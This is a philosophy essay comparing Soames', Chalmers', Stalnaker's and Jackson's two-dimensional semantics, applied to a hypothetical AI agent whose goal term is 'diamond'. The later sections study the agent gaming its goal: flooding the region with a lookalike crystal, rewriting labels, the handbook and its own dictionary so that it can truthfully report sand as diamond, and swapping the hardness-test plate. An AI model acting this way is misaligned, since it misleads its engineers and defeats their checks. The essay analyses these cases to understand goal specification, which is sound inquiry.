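2. "Knows" operates on primary intensions. So in any world, Ann knows that diamond is fireproof if and only if she knows that the common clear, hard crystal is fireproof.
3. In v2 the common crystal is Z. Ann has tested it there and knows that it is fireproof. So "Ann knows that diamond is fireproof" is true at v2, even with v1 as actual.
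4. "Necessarily" operates on secondary intensions. With v1 as actual, "diamond" applies to C at v2, and C burns there. So "Diamond is fireproof" is false at v2.
5. The conditional therefore has a true first half and a false second half at v2, which makes the whole sentence false.
6. But the sentence is true, because nobody can know something that is not so.

Soames states the general argument in terms of substitution. If two sentences S₁ and S₂ have the same primary intension, the strong theory gives "Ann knows that S₁" and "Ann knows that S₂" the same secondary intension. The theory therefore implies that replacing one with the other after "necessarily" doesn't affect the truth of the whole sentence. In English, such replacements do affect its truth. If we put the description in the first half of the example and leave "diamond" in the second, the sentence really is false.

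The argument also works with "believes", although beliefs can be false. Soames holds that if "diamond" refers to C, then anyone in any possible situation who believes that diamond is hard believes something about C. On the strong theory, the belief Ann has in v2 would be about Z.

Josh Dever pointed out that this reasoning assumes compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a whole depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. A two-dimensionalist could reject that principle. One way to do this, which Dever credits to Chalmers, is to let "actually" pick out the believer's own world whenever it occurs in a report of belief inside a modal sentence. Soames replies that this still gets the subject matter wrong, since a believer in v2 would again be thinking about whatever is common in v2. But he accepts Dever's more general point that the argument refutes the combination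 of claims that make up the strong theory, not every possible two-dimensional theory.

The weak theory avoids this problem because it counts Ann's knowledge as knowledge about C. Soames objects instead to the ways it could make the description rigid. If "Aristotle" meant "the actual such-and-such", then people in other possible situations could not know that Aristotle was a genius without having beliefs about our world, which they plainly could. The alternative is to use Kaplan's operator "dthat", which turns a description into a term that contributes only the thing described. But then knowledge about particular things becomes far too easy to get. An agent could accept, without any investigation, that dthat[the clear, hard crystal common here], if there is one, is common here. On the weak theory, it would thereby know, of C itself, that C is common in the region. One can block this by requiring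 the agent to know already which substance the description picks out, but that prior knowledge then needs another explanation. Soames suspects that this other explanation would make the two-dimensional one unnecessary.

### Conceivable worlds that could not have been

Soames' own explanation distinguishes two kinds of possibility but gives the sentence only one content. He treats a possible world as a world-state rather than another universe. A world-state is a maximally complete property that the universe could have, or that someone could conceive it as having. Some world-states are metaphysically possible, meaning that the universe could have been that way. Others are only epistemically possible, meaning that the universe could not have been that way, but nobody can know a priori that it isn't.

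If a paperweight is made of wood and could not have been made of anything else, a person who has not checked can still coherently conceive of a world-state in which this very paperweight is made of plastic. She rules out that world-state when she learns that the paperweight is wooden. "This paperweight is made of wood" is necessary because the paperweight is wooden in every metaphysically possible world-state in which it exists, and a posteriori because in some epistemically possible world-states it is made of something else. Similarly, an agent that wonders whether diamond is a carbon lattice is wondering about the composition of C, and has to eliminate the hypothesis that C is something other than carbon. On Jackson's account, it would instead be eliminating worlds such as v2, in which a different crystal is the common one.

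Jackson objected that such world-states are incoherent, because they would contain something made of wood that was made of plastic. Soames replies that this assumes an object has its essential properties in every epistemically possible world-state, which he denies. An object could not have lacked its essential properties, but it doesn't follow that anyone can tell a priori that it has them. This reply seems right, but it commits Soames to the idea that people can conceive of a particular object in ways that it could not have been, whereas Kripke had redescribed such episodes as thoughts about a different object that looks the same.

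There is some dispute about how much of this is already in Kripke. Soames (2006), in *The Philosophical Significance of The Kripkean Necessary Aposteriori*, finds two routes to the necessary a posteriori in Kripke's work. He thinks the first was correct and led to the distinction between the two kinds of possibility, while the second was a mistake and encouraged a revival of older views. *Kripke’s sole route to the necessary a posteriori* (2020) responds that the second route is not in *Naming and Necessity* at all. Chen (2020), in *Two-Dimensionalism, Epistemic Possibility and Metaphysical Possibility*, quotes a passage that two-dimensionalists could build on, in which Kripke says that a corresponding qualitative statement might have been false given qualitatively identical evidence.

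The same distinction underlies Soames' criticism of Stalnaker. Soames holds up his briefcase, someone asks what it is made of, and he answers that it is cow leather. Let the briefcase in his hand be cow leather in i, pigskin in j and vinyl in k. Assuming that a briefcase could not have been made of a different material, Stalnaker has to treat the briefcases in j and k as different ones. The left half of this table gives his matrix for "It is made of cow leather", and the right half gives the one Soames prefers, in which all three columns concern the same briefcase:

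| | i | j | k | | i | j | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i | T | T | T | | T | F | F |
| j | F | F | F | | T | F | F |
| k | F | F | F | | T | F | F |

Stalnaker says the hearer doesn't know which row is right and so uses the diagonal instead. Soames replies that the hearer knows what the answer means, because he can see the briefcase and knows what cow leather is. The speaker and hearer also take for granted that Soames is holding this briefcase, which should already exclude any world where he is holding a different one. In the matrix on the right, every row is the same and contains both T and F, so the sentence is informative without diagonalization.

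This seems a strong point against Stalnaker when the named object is in plain view. It is weaker in the case of O'Leary, who cannot similarly tell that the names he hears in the evening and the morning belong to one planet. Soames holds that "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" each contribute only Venus to a proposition. He therefore accepts the surprising consequence that "Hesperus is Phosphorus" expresses the same trivial proposition as "Hesperus is Hesperus", and that people can know it a priori. He treats "Water is H2O" differently because he takes "H2O" to be a description of a molecular structure.

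An agent could easily end up in O'Leary's position. Suppose it learns "diamond" from the samples and "adamant" from a shipping list, and both name C. On Soames' account, the proposition expressed by "Diamond is adamant" is a priori, but the agent might still send away the adamant while searching for diamond. To explain this behaviour, Soames would have to cite other facts, such as which sentences the agent accepts and what it believes about each word. He is willing to do so, because he distinguishes what a sentence means from the further information people gain from it. A critic might reply that this further information plays the role for which Chalmers introduced the primary intension.

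### What Chalmers accepts and what he disowns

In his reply, Chalmers says that much of Soames' target is not a view he holds. Going through the claims one at a time gives the following result:

| Claim that Soames attributes to two-dimensionalists | Chalmers' response |
|---|---|
| The first dimension concerns contexts in which someone utters the sentence | Rejects it |
| Understanding a sentence consists in knowing its primary intension | Is unsure |
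| Necessary a posteriori sentences have a necessary secondary intension and a contingent primary one, and contingent a priori sentences the reverse | Accepts it with slight changes |
| Descriptions fix the reference of all names and kind terms | Rejects it |
| Names and kind terms are synonymous with rigid descriptions | Rejects it |
| No proposition is both necessary and a posteriori | Treats it as optional, though Jackson holds it |
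| "Knows that S" works as the strong or the weak theory says | Says that, as far as he knows, nobody has defended either in print |
| "Knows that S" depends on both intensions | Has defended a version of it |

The first rejection allows Chalmers to agree with Soames that "water" is not an indexical. In his example, it could be a priori that heat causes heat sensations even if every possible use of "heat" refers to the motion of molecules. Someone who accepted that something else, X, causes heat sensations should then conclude that X is heat, even though no possible use of the word refers to X.

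Soames uses an example about twins to show that a speaker can have a referent without a reference-fixing description. Castor and Pollux are exact duplicates with exactly matching surroundings, so every purely qualitative description that fits one also fits the other, but each refers to himself when he says "I". Chalmers replies that "I" has a simple primary intension, which maps a centred world to whoever is at its centre, so the example counts against descriptions but not against intensions.

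Chalmers also complains that Soames doubts scrutability without giving any argument against it. This seems partly fair, but Soames does use his point about Tegucigalpa and Honduras to question whether speakers could still identify referents in scenarios described without names or kind terms. Chalmers' account requires that they could, at least when he treats scenarios as centred worlds.

Chalmers then argues that Soames has built a two-dimensional system himself. Soames has a set of epistemically possible world-states and, for each of them, a set of the states that would be metaphysically possible if it obtained. One can define an intension over each set. A necessary a posteriori sentence is true at every state in the second set and false at some state in the first, which is just how Chalmers characterises such sentences.

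Chalmers also finds an inconsistency in Soames's system. Soames holds that sentences of the form "P if and only if actually P" are a priori. If P is "Diamond is common here" and is in fact true, then at a metaphysically possible world-state w where C is rare, P is false but "actually P" is true, so the whole sentence is false. Yet if the sentence is a priori, it should be true at every epistemically possible world-state. So w cannot be epistemically possible, although Soames suggests that all metaphysically possible world-states are. Chalmers advises him to give up that suggestion. The sets of epistemically and metaphysically possible world-states would then overlap only at the actual world-state, which would make the system look even more like two separate dimensions.

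The main remaining difference is over "Hesperus is Phosphorus". Chalmers builds epistemic possibilities without using particular objects such as Venus, so some of these possibilities contain two bodies where Soames allows only one. Chalmers is a pluralist and is willing to keep both kinds of possibility. Those about particular objects may be useful for describing what someone thinks about this paperweight, and qualitative ones for describing what the two names leave open. Soames could accept most of this as a description of how people reason, but he would still deny that the qualitative possibilities have anything to do with what the names mean.

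### The nesting problem

Chalmers avoids the argument about fireproof diamond by disowning the strong theory of "knows". Disowning descriptivism would not have been enough, because the argument requires only two sentences with the same primary intension and different secondary intensions. "P" and "actually P" are such a pair whether or not names have descriptive meaning.

A similar problem affects his own notion of the a priori. Graeme Forbes raised a puzzle of this sort about factive expressions, which can only introduce truths, in 2011. Chalmers and Brian Rabern replied in 2014 that two-dimensional semantics can deal with what they called the nesting problem. Suppose we define "It is a priori that S" directly from the primary intension:

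"It is a priori that S" is true at (v, w) if and only if |S|(u, u) is true for every world u.

Let S be "Diamond is the clear, hard crystal common here", with v1 as actual. Its diagonal is T, T, so "It is a priori that S" is true at every pair of worlds, including (v1, v2). But S is false at (v1, v2), because the common crystal there is Z. So "If it is a priori that S, then S" is false at that pair, which makes "Necessarily, if it is a priori that S, then S" false. This is a bad result, because it seems nothing could be a priori without being true.

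A simple repair is to add a second condition to the definition, that |S|(v, w) is also true. The principle then holds automatically. The drawback is that apriority becomes contingent. S is a priori, but it would not have been if Z had been the common crystal. This seems acceptable, since people in that situation could hardly know a priori that C was the common crystal when it wasn't. The same condition would make the sentence about fireproof diamond true, but adding it doesn't solve the problem for "believes", since people can believe things that are false.

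The hybrid view does better here. On that view, "Ann believes that diamond is fireproof" is true at a world only if Ann accepts something at that world with the same secondary intension as our sentence "diamond is fireproof" and a suitably related primary intension. Ann's thought about Z in v2 fails the first requirement, because our sentence is about C. So the report is false at v2, as Soames thinks it should be.

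Soames has a different objection to the hybrid view, which depends on speakers having slightly different roles for the same term. Ann requires diamonds to be clear and hard, while Ben requires them to be hard and local. If v1 is actual, both are talking about C, and their roles are similar enough for each to report what the other knows. Ann knows without looking that diamond, if it exists, is clear. So Ben should be able to say truly, "Ann knows a priori that diamond, if it exists, is clear." But in Ben's use, "Diamond, if it exists, is clear" has a primary intension that is false in some scenarios. Ann then knows something a priori even though the sentence Ben uses to state it is not a priori for him.

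Chalmers could say that his Core Thesis concerns a sentence as a particular speaker uses it, and doesn't imply anything about when someone else's report is true. He says that two-dimensionalism may not require any specific theory of such reports, and that one could even combine it with Soames' theory. But "It is knowable a priori that S" would then no longer match the notion of apriority that his framework defines. This mismatch is awkward for a theory of English, but matters little for a theory of how Ann reasons with her own words.

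### A goal term without a descriptive role

On Soames' view, if v1 is actual, the agent's word "diamond" means C and nothing more. The engineers may have used the role to introduce the word, perhaps by saying that it would name the clear, hard crystal on the bench. Everyone at the mine may believe that diamond is clear and hard, and anyone who hears "There is diamond in the north shaft" may expect to find something that looks like the samples. None of this makes clarity or hardness part of what "diamond" means. If a later test showed that C was cloudy beneath a clear coating, the agent would have to give up a belief about diamond, but its word would keep its referent and its meaning.

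Chalmers and Soames agree that an agent in v1 can't satisfy its goal by replacing the local carbon with Z. They disagree about an agent in v1 that rejects the claim "If my samples are Z, then diamond is Z." For Chalmers, if the role gives the primary intension of "diamond", this agent has either reasoned badly or changed the word's meaning. For Soames, the agent may fully understand the word but be wrong about how the word got its referent.

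His view also allows two agents to behave quite differently while having the same goal term with the same meaning. One might collect whatever is clear and hard, while the other X-rays every crystal and keeps only the carbon. In v1 both are looking for diamond, and the first will bring back some of the wrong stones if a lookalike turns up. The engineers could use the meaning of "diamond" to call this a mistake, but not to tell either agent how to search. If they wanted anything clear and hard, "diamond" was the wrong word for their goal.

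## What each account says when the role-filler or the usage changes

Whether "diamond" was the right word for the goal depends on what the agent would do if it learned what its samples consist of, or if it could replace the region's common crystal with another or get people to use "diamond" for something else. Chalmers, Jackson, Stalnaker and Soames did not write about agents that manufacture crystals, so most of the verdicts below are inferences from their stated positions. Only Yablo's and Schroeter's examples and the replies to them come from the literature.

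Suppose the region has 20 units of natural clear, hard crystal, which is C in v1 and Z in v2. The agent scores each option by how many new units of diamond it would produce.

### Discovery

The agent has a credence of 0.6 in v1 and 0.4 in v2. It has a recipe that yields 10 units of C and another that yields 8 units of Z. It can also test its samples and then follow the matching recipe, but the test uses up enough material to reduce the yield by one unit.

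| Option | Diamond if v1 is actual | Diamond if v2 is actual | Expected diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make C | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Make Z | 0 | 8 | 3.2 |
| Test, then make the matching crystal | 9 | 7 | 8.2 |

The last figure is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 7. The result doesn't depend much on the exact credences. If p is the credence in v1, the expected yield is 10p for making C, 8(1 − p) for making Z, and 7 + 2p for testing, so testing is best whenever p is between 0.1 and 0.875.

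All four accounts can support testing, but they describe the agent's uncertainty differently. On Chalmers' account, the agent understands its word but doesn't know which scenario is actual. The primary intension has the value C at v1 and Z at v2, and the agent weights each yield by its credence in that scenario. Jackson could describe the case in nearly the same way, except that the agent would share with the engineers the rule linking the word to the crystal.

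For Stalnaker, the agent doesn't fully know what its own word means. "Diamond" means C if v1 is actual and Z if v2 is, so an agent that doesn't know the chemistry doesn't know the meaning either, and it would learn both from one laboratory test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly describes O'Leary as not fully understanding two names because he doesn't know an ordinary empirical fact.

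Soames would say that the agent is uncertain about the composition of a particular substance, which is C if v1 is actual. The agent therefore doesn't know which recipe makes more of the stuff on the bench. The credences and yields are the same as before, and so is the recommendation.

On Soames's and Stalnaker's accounts, if v1 is actual, the content of the agent's goal is that there should be a lot of C. By that standard, making C scores 10 whichever world is actual, and testing can only lower the score. But the agent can't apply this standard, because it doesn't know that its word refers to C. It has to score each option by what the word will turn out to refer to, which gives the values on the diagonal. Both philosophers can accept this as a point about acting under ignorance without treating the diagonal as part of the word's meaning.

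Stalnaker's description also makes it less obvious how to add up the scores. If the agent doesn't know which of two goals it has, the figure of 8.2 combines units of C under one goal with units of Z under the other, and someone has to decide how much a unit of Z is worth in units of C. On Chalmers' and Jackson's accounts, it is natural to count a unit of whatever plays the role as one unit of diamond. Stalnaker could adopt the same convention, but that would be a further decision about the goal. The choice makes little difference here, since testing still beats making C as long as one unit of Z is worth more than about 0.21 units of C.

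The test is worth running only if the agent acts on the result. Suppose it finds Z but goes on making C, because it still calls only C "diamond". Its expected yield from testing is then 0.6 × 9 = 5.4, less than it would get by making C without a test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Dowell's argument that this can happen to people, since someone who merely supposes a surprising hypothesis may classify things differently from someone who has come to believe it. Engineers who ask the agent in advance what it would call "diamond" in v2 are only asking it to suppose, so its answer may not match how it classifies things after the test.

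### A new role-filler

Now suppose the agent has done the test and knows that v1 is actual. It can make 10 units of C or 30 units of Z. Thirty units is more than the region's natural stock of C, so if the agent makes Z, Z will become the common clear, hard crystal there.

| | Make 10 units of C | Make 30 units of Z |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid "diamond" | 10 | 0 |
| "The clear, hard crystal common here" | 10 | 30 |

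The rigid term applies to C whatever the agent does, but the description applies to whichever crystal is common after the agent acts. An agent with the description as its goal term would therefore do better to flood the region with Z.

One formula for each term covers both this choice and the decision about testing. Let P(v) be the agent's credence that v is actual, and let o be the outcome of an action if v is actual. Let N(x, o) be the number of units of substance x that the agent makes in o, and let R(w) again be the role-filler in w. The expected score of the action is then

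- for the rigid term, the sum over all v of P(v) × N(R(v), o);
- for the description, the sum over all v of P(v) × N(R(o), o).

The two sums can differ only if the action changes what fills the role, so that R(o) and R(v) are different substances. When the agent was deciding whether to test, it could make at most 10 units of anything, too few to displace the 20 already there, so both terms gave the scores in the first table.

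The rigid term and the description have the same diagonal, so the diagonal can't determine which formula the agent should use. If the engineers ask only "What is diamond if the samples turn out to be Z?", an agent with either term will answer "Z". To find out which term the agent has, they would have to ask whether it could make diamond by swapping the region's crystals.

Everyone agrees that "diamond" applies to Z if v2 is actual, but in v2 the samples were Z from the start. This agreement therefore doesn't support the objection that the agent could make "diamond" apply to Z by making Z common. Even if the agent did so, the engineers would still have labelled samples of C at a time when C was common. Since Chalmers' scenarios specify a time as well as an individual, he can centre this world on the day of the labelling and treat it as one where "diamond" applies to C, even considered as actual.

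The description "the clear, hard crystal that was common here on the day of the labelling" is not rigid, because another crystal could have been common that day. Yet it scores 10 and 0, just like the rigid term, because the agent can't change what used to be common. For choices about the future, engineers could therefore get the behaviour of a rigid term by putting a date in the description. The two would still differ about pasts that never happened, for example about whether miners would have dug up diamond if the seams had always contained Z.

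A role that includes the word "now" is harder to handle. Suppose that each morning the agent resets "diamond" to refer to whichever clear, hard crystal is common that day. Flooding the region with Z scores 0 under today's reference, but counts as making 30 units of diamond under tomorrow's. "Today" works the same way, and someone who promises to finish a job today doesn't keep the promise by finishing tomorrow, even though that day will then be called "today". The agent will leave the region alone if it compares its plans using what "diamond" refers to when it decides, but will flood the region if its program waits for the outcome and uses what the word refers to then.

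The four philosophers could agree about all of this. Each would score the options 10 and 0 if "diamond" is rigid, and 10 and 30 under the description. They disagree about whether a role helps give the rigid term its meaning, but the agent's choice depends on whether the term is rigid and on how the engineers dated the role.

However, Jackson's account allows some goal terms to behave like the description, since the A-intension and C-intension of "right" are probably the same. Suppose "welfare" worked the same way and its role were something like "what people seek for its own sake". An agent could then raise its score by getting people to seek something easier to supply. The engineers might have wanted this result if they thought people's own aims should settle what is good for them, but they might equally have been horrified by it.

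Conditionals may also cause trouble. The agent uses indicative conditionals to learn what its samples are ("If the samples are Z, then diamond is Z") and subjunctive ones to compare plans ("If I flooded the region with Z, there would be more diamond"). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Diego Marconi argues that giving every word two intensions creates something like an ambiguity, which makes subjunctive conditionals hard to interpret. Chalmers denies that there is an ambiguity, because the two intensions are necessarily correlated. Even without an ambiguity, an agent could confuse the two kinds of conditional by accepting the indicative one and then using it to evaluate a plan.

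### Relabelling

Suppose instead that the agent in v1 has no crystals but has 1,000 units of sand. It changes the labels on the shelves, rewrites the engineers' handbook and edits its own dictionary, until everyone at the mine, including the agent, uses "diamond" for sand. It then reports, "There are 1,000 units of diamond here," and the report is true.

The agent's score is 0 by the term it started with. The sentence is true only as people use it afterwards, when it means that there are 1,000 units of sand. For Soames and Stalnaker, the score is 0 because the original word meant C and the sand contains none. Chalmers and Jackson would add that sand is not the sort of clear, hard crystal that the word's role requires. A full description of the relabelled mine includes the fact that people call sand "diamond", but it doesn't follow a priori that sand is diamond, for the same reason that steel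 isn't diamond in v3.

Stalnaker's matrices have rows for changed usage because he wants to explain misunderstandings. In one of his examples, a policeman tells a driver he should be wearing his glasses. The driver says "I've got contacts", and the policeman replies that he doesn't care who the driver knows. To represent this exchange, Stalnaker needs one row where the driver's words are about lenses and another where they are about friends. Likewise, in a row for the relabelled mine, "There is a lot of diamond" would express the proposition that there is a lot of sand. That proposition is true at that world, so the sentence's diagonal is true there.

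An agent whose goal was to make the diagonal true could therefore achieve it by changing what its words mean. Stalnaker, however, uses the diagonal to explain what people communicate when they don't know what some of their words refer to, and to describe some of their beliefs. He doesn't propose it as a goal. When O'Leary learns that "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is true, he learns something about the sky because he can't control what the names mean. An agent that can change what they mean can make the sentence true without learning anything about the sky.

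### Yablo's conditional

Yablo has an argument that might seem to help the relabelling agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that by ordinary standards the following is a priori: if my word "wing" actually means tail, and horses have tails, then horses have wings. Applied to the mine, the reasoning would run roughly as follows:

1. My word "diamond" means sand.
2. There are 1,000 units of sand here.
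3. So my sentence "There are 1,000 units of diamond here" is true.
4. So there are 1,000 units of diamond here.

Yablo challenges Chalmers' Core Thesis, which requires every a priori sentence to be true at every scenario. If conditionals like the one about wings are a priori, every sentence is false at some scenario. Even "2² = 4" would be false at a scenario where it means that tomatoes are numbers.

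Chalmers replies that the claim about "wing" concerns how somebody uses a word, and that nothing about the anatomy of horses follows from it a priori. Step 4 follows from step 3 only if the agent uses "diamond" in step 4 with the meaning step 1 gives the quoted word. Yablo assumes that the agent does, and Chalmers rejects the assumption. His reply seems right about primary intensions, because he defines them using the thinker's present word.

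Chalmers allows that conditionals such as "if 'tail' means leg, then tails are legs", an example he takes from Yablo, may still be acceptable as ordinary indicatives. If so, his fallback definition, which is based on what a thinker should conclude on accepting a hypothesis, may make "tails are legs" true at a scenario where "tail" means leg, though his main definition does not. He thinks the fallback might be understood in a way that avoids this, but he isn't sure. A designer who trained an agent on the fallback would have to check how the agent reasons about hypotheses about what its own words mean.

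Even if Yablo is right, the agent has no reason to relabel anything. His conditional is about what follows if the word already means something unexpected, but the agent knows that "diamond" means C and is considering what would happen if it changed the meaning. The subjunctive version of the conditional applies to that question, and it is false, since horses would not have wings if people called their tails "wings".

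The conditional matters more to an agent that isn't sure what its word already means. Suppose it finds a memo suggesting that the engineers have used "diamond" for sand all along, and it gives this a credence of 0.05. If it reasons from 1 to 4, it will expect 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 units of diamond from the sand, but only 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 from making C. It will therefore hand over the sand, even though it is 95% confident that the engineers didn't use "diamond" for sand.

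Chalmers could say that if the agent identifies diamond by its look and hardness, the memo is evidence about the engineers' instruction, not about whether sand is diamond, so the expected amount of diamond in the sand is 0. But if the agent uses "diamond" for whatever the engineers mean by it, 50 is the correct figure under its own use of the word. The engineers could avoid this result by not counting a unit of sand as equal to a unit of C. Stalnaker's description required the same decision about scale for the choice between C and Z, but here the decision reverses the recommendation.

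### Two candidates for one role

In the cases so far, only one crystal has filled the role at a time. Laura Schroeter (2005), whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, describes a scenario in which both H2O and XYZ are nearby, but a speaker may have used "water" only in dealings with one of them. She argues that, by ordinary standards, which liquid counts as water depends on which has the right causal connection to that very word, and that without such a connection no verdict would be justified.

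Suppose that C fills the mine's northern seam, an equal amount of Z fills the southern seam, and the engineers took all their samples from the north. The description "the clear, hard crystal common here" doesn't single out either one. Most people would presumably say that "diamond" applies to C, because C is what the engineers labelled. Soames and Stalnaker would expect this, since they explain the reference of kind terms by how speakers came to use them.

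The case is more awkward for Chalmers, because Schroeter concludes that a primary intension has no value at a scenario that doesn't contain the word. If she is right, there is no longer any scenario at which "Language exists" is false, and the problem with contextual intensions returns. One might reply that her example shows this only for scenarios with rival candidates. If a world without language contains a single clear, hard crystal, the agent can still work out what its word applies to. Even if there are two and the agent can't say which is diamond, it can still say that nobody there speaks.

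Elliott, McQueen and Weber (2013), in *Epistemic Two-Dimensionalism and Arguments From Epistemic Misclassification*, defend Chalmers in a different way. They point out that his framework doesn't assign particular intensions to particular words, so if a proposed intension wrongly makes some sentence a priori, a two-dimensionalist can choose another. They suggest that the condition for a name might include a fact about its use, such as that the referent is the most natural object at the causal origin of people's practice with the name. A similar condition for "diamond" would pick out C in the mine with two seams, because the practice began with samples of C.

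They use the same idea against an argument by Speaks about the name "Mick Jagger". Speaks supposes that two equally important halves of a collection of properties, F and G, together fix the name's reference. If one person is the F and somebody else is the G, there is no reason to prefer either, so the name refers to nobody. It would then be a priori that if Jagger exists and is the F but not the G, nothing is the G. Speaks finds this implausible, because knowing that one person has a property shouldn't reveal a priori whether anyone else has an independent one.

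Elliott and colleagues reply that sometimes it does. If Charlie is the tallest person in the world and rich, then we know a priori that nobody else is the tallest person in the world and tidy. Being tallest and rich neither requires nor excludes being tallest and tidy, but only one person can be the tallest. Similarly, if both halves of the condition for "Mick Jagger" include the same causal origin, then one person can't satisfy one half while someone else satisfies the other. Elliott and colleagues also mention conditions too simple to divide in this way, such as the condition that the referent is whoever other speakers use the name for.

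The agent would have a serious problem if two crystals each filled half of the role. If the only clear crystal in the region turned out to be soft, the only hard one turned out to be cloudy, and clarity and hardness mattered equally, "diamond" would apply to nothing. Every option would then score 0, and the agent would have no reason to prefer any of them. If the condition also mentions the causal origin of the word, the agent can check which crystal the samples are.

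Relabelling changes what some conditions about usage pick out, but not others. Suppose the agent's condition is "whatever people at the mine currently use the word 'diamond' for". If the agent applies this condition again after the handbook has changed, it will count the sand. If the condition is instead "whatever lies at the origin of the practice that the engineers began with these samples", the agent will still count only C, because editing the handbook doesn't change what was on the bench. The choice between the two conditions therefore matters to the engineers, even though both would have picked out C before the handbook changed.

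### A term that means whatever plays the role

Engineers who want the agent to follow the role could say so when they introduce the word, as Evans did when he introduced "Julius" as a name for whoever invented the zip. Stalnaker accepts the usual account of "Julius" and objects only to treating every name as if someone had introduced it this way.

Let R be the role "clear, hard crystal common here". The engineers can introduce a new word, "glint", by either of these stipulations:

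- "Glint" names the substance that in fact plays R.
- "Glint" applies, in any situation, to whatever plays R in that situation.

The stipulation modelled on "Julius", about what in fact plays R, makes "glint" rigid, so flooding the region with Z scores 0 in v1. Stalnaker and Soames could still hold that the word's content is just the substance C, and that the engineers' stipulation explains how it got that content.

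If the engineers stipulate that "glint" applies to whatever plays R in each situation, the word abbreviates a description, and flooding the region scores 30. Role-following can then be semantic on all four accounts. The word's primary intension (Chalmers) or A-intension (Jackson) would follow R, and so would its secondary intension. For Stalnaker, the role would be part of the word's ordinary content, so diagonalization wouldn't be needed. Soames denies that ordinary names and kind terms abbreviate descriptions, but his arguments don't rule out introducing a word that does. Relabelling still scores 0, because the agent can't make sand play R by calling it "glint".

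The agent now has to know what "clear", "hard", "common" and "here" apply to, and the same changes can affect these words. Suppose the agent checks whether a crystal is hard by seeing if it scratches a glass plate on the bench. If the agent replaces the plate with soft wax, rock sugar will pass the test. The agent could then make 500 units of clear rock sugar, enough to become the common clear crystal in the region. If "hard" means "able to scratch whatever plate is on the bench", the agent scores 500. If "hard" refers to the degree of hardness that the samples had, it scores 0. The engineers' definition of "glint" is compatible with either reading.

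"Clear" may pose a different difficulty if it means something like "looks clear to the engineers". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Yablo's example of ovals. If people recognise ovals by how shapes strike them visually, then nobody can know a priori whether a given equation describes an oval, and they have to look at the shape. Similarly, an agent with a full physical description of a crystal might have to show it to someone to find out whether it is clear. Chalmers answers that a thinker could in principle always do without such an ability to recognise things, except perhaps for the most basic concepts. Even if he is right, an agent that can't carry out the reasoning would still have to ask the engineers to look.

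Chalmers' neutral vocabulary is meant to depend on no facts about the agent's surroundings, so writing R in it might end the search. Stalnaker would like to have such a language but doubts that it is possible, because people can only describe the world with the things and properties they find in it. He adds that they can usually find words that are neutral about whatever is in dispute in a given context. The engineers might therefore replace "hard" with a reference to a particular steel file in a locked drawer, so that the agent could change the plate without changing the test. They would have to reconsider this wording if the agent found a way to open the drawer.

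## When a revised role is a change of meaning

The agent may also reword the role. Suppose v1 is actual and the agent has so far identified diamond as "the clear, hard crystal found here". It then finds dark stones in the north shaft, and the laboratory finds that they have the same lattice as the labelled samples. The agent drops "clear" from the role. It may have learned something about diamond, or it may have changed what it means by the word.

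The answer depends partly on how the agent was using "clear". One agent, the substance agent, uses "diamond" to name the substance that the clear, hard crystals here are made of, so the dark stones are also diamond. This agent has to give up the belief that every diamond is clear, but it can keep the role unchanged because the clear pieces still identify C. Another agent, the form agent, requires each stone to be clear, so its word "diamond" covers only the clear form of C, much as "ice" covers only the frozen form of water. If the form agent starts to call the dark stones diamond, it has revised the role.

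### Quine on revision

In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) argued against a fundamental split between analytic truths, which hold because of what words mean, and synthetic truths, which hold because of the facts. He compared human knowledge to a fabric that touches experience only along its edges. When experience conflicts with our beliefs, we have many choices about which ones to change. We can keep any statement if we change enough of the others, and "no statement is immune to revision". Some had proposed simplifying quantum mechanics by giving up the law of excluded middle, which says that either a statement or its negation is true. Quine asked how this differed in principle from replacing Newton's physics with Einstein's.

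The agent could keep the sentence "Every diamond is clear" and blame the laboratory's instruments, or it could accept the dark stones as diamonds and give the sentence up. If analytic sentences are the ones people can rationally keep whatever happens, then every sentence seems to be analytic. If they are the ones no evidence could rationally overturn, then none is. On either definition, no special class of sentences spells out what "diamond" means.

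Ned Block and Stalnaker took up the dispute in *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap* (1999). According to Ball's *Two-Dimensionalism and the Social Character of Meaning*, they took Quine's side against Chalmers by denying that he could determine primary intensions in a way that satisfies the Core Thesis. They argued in part that any expression could have meant anything, which is also Chalmers' reason for rejecting contextual intensions. He relies instead on the thinker's own verdicts about scenarios, but these can change, and a Quinean will ask when a word keeps its meaning despite a new verdict.

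In a 1956 reply to Quine, H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson suggested that a person can give up a statement either by admitting that it was false or by changing one of the concepts in it. If "bachelor" came to mean a sociable man, people would stop accepting "All bachelors are unmarried", but this would not show that the sentence is open to revision with its present meaning. Chalmers (2011), in *Revisability and Conceptual Change in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism"*, accepts the distinction but thinks a Quinean can fairly ask for a principled way to draw it, which he tries to provide.

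### A test with conditional credences

Chalmers starts from a 1955 paper by Carnap. To find out what a German speaker means by "Pferd" (horse), Carnap proposed describing possible cases to the speaker and asking what the word applies to in each. On this approach, if the speaker later judges the same case differently, the word has changed its meaning.

In Chalmers' example, Fred says that all bachelors are untidy. Shown a tidy unmarried man of 25, he replies that bachelors must be over 30. Shown a man of 35 with a spotless flat, he points to the mess in the sock drawer. Fred can keep accepting his sentence indefinitely by making such replies. In the case of the 25-year-old, whether Fred has changed what he means by "bachelor" depends on what he would have said if someone had described such a man to him beforehand. If he would already have denied that the man was a bachelor, his judgement was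 prefigured, and he had an unusual concept from the start. If not, his judgement was postfigured, and he has changed what he means.

People make mistakes, so Chalmers replaces Fred's actual verdicts with the ones Fred would give after ideal reasoning. He also has Fred consider each case as actual, which turns Carnap's intension into a primary intension. Chalmers usually defines primary intensions by what is a priori, but Quine's followers reject the notion of the a priori, so he offers a version of the test that uses only credences.

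Let cr(S|E) be the agent's credence in S on the supposition that E is true. Bayesians, who treat rational belief in terms of probabilities, hold that an agent that learns only E should set its new credence in S equal to its old cr(S|E), a rule called conditionalization. Chalmers adds the condition that S keeps its content. So if a fully rational agent learns only E and its new credence in S differs from its old cr(S|E), the content of S must have changed.

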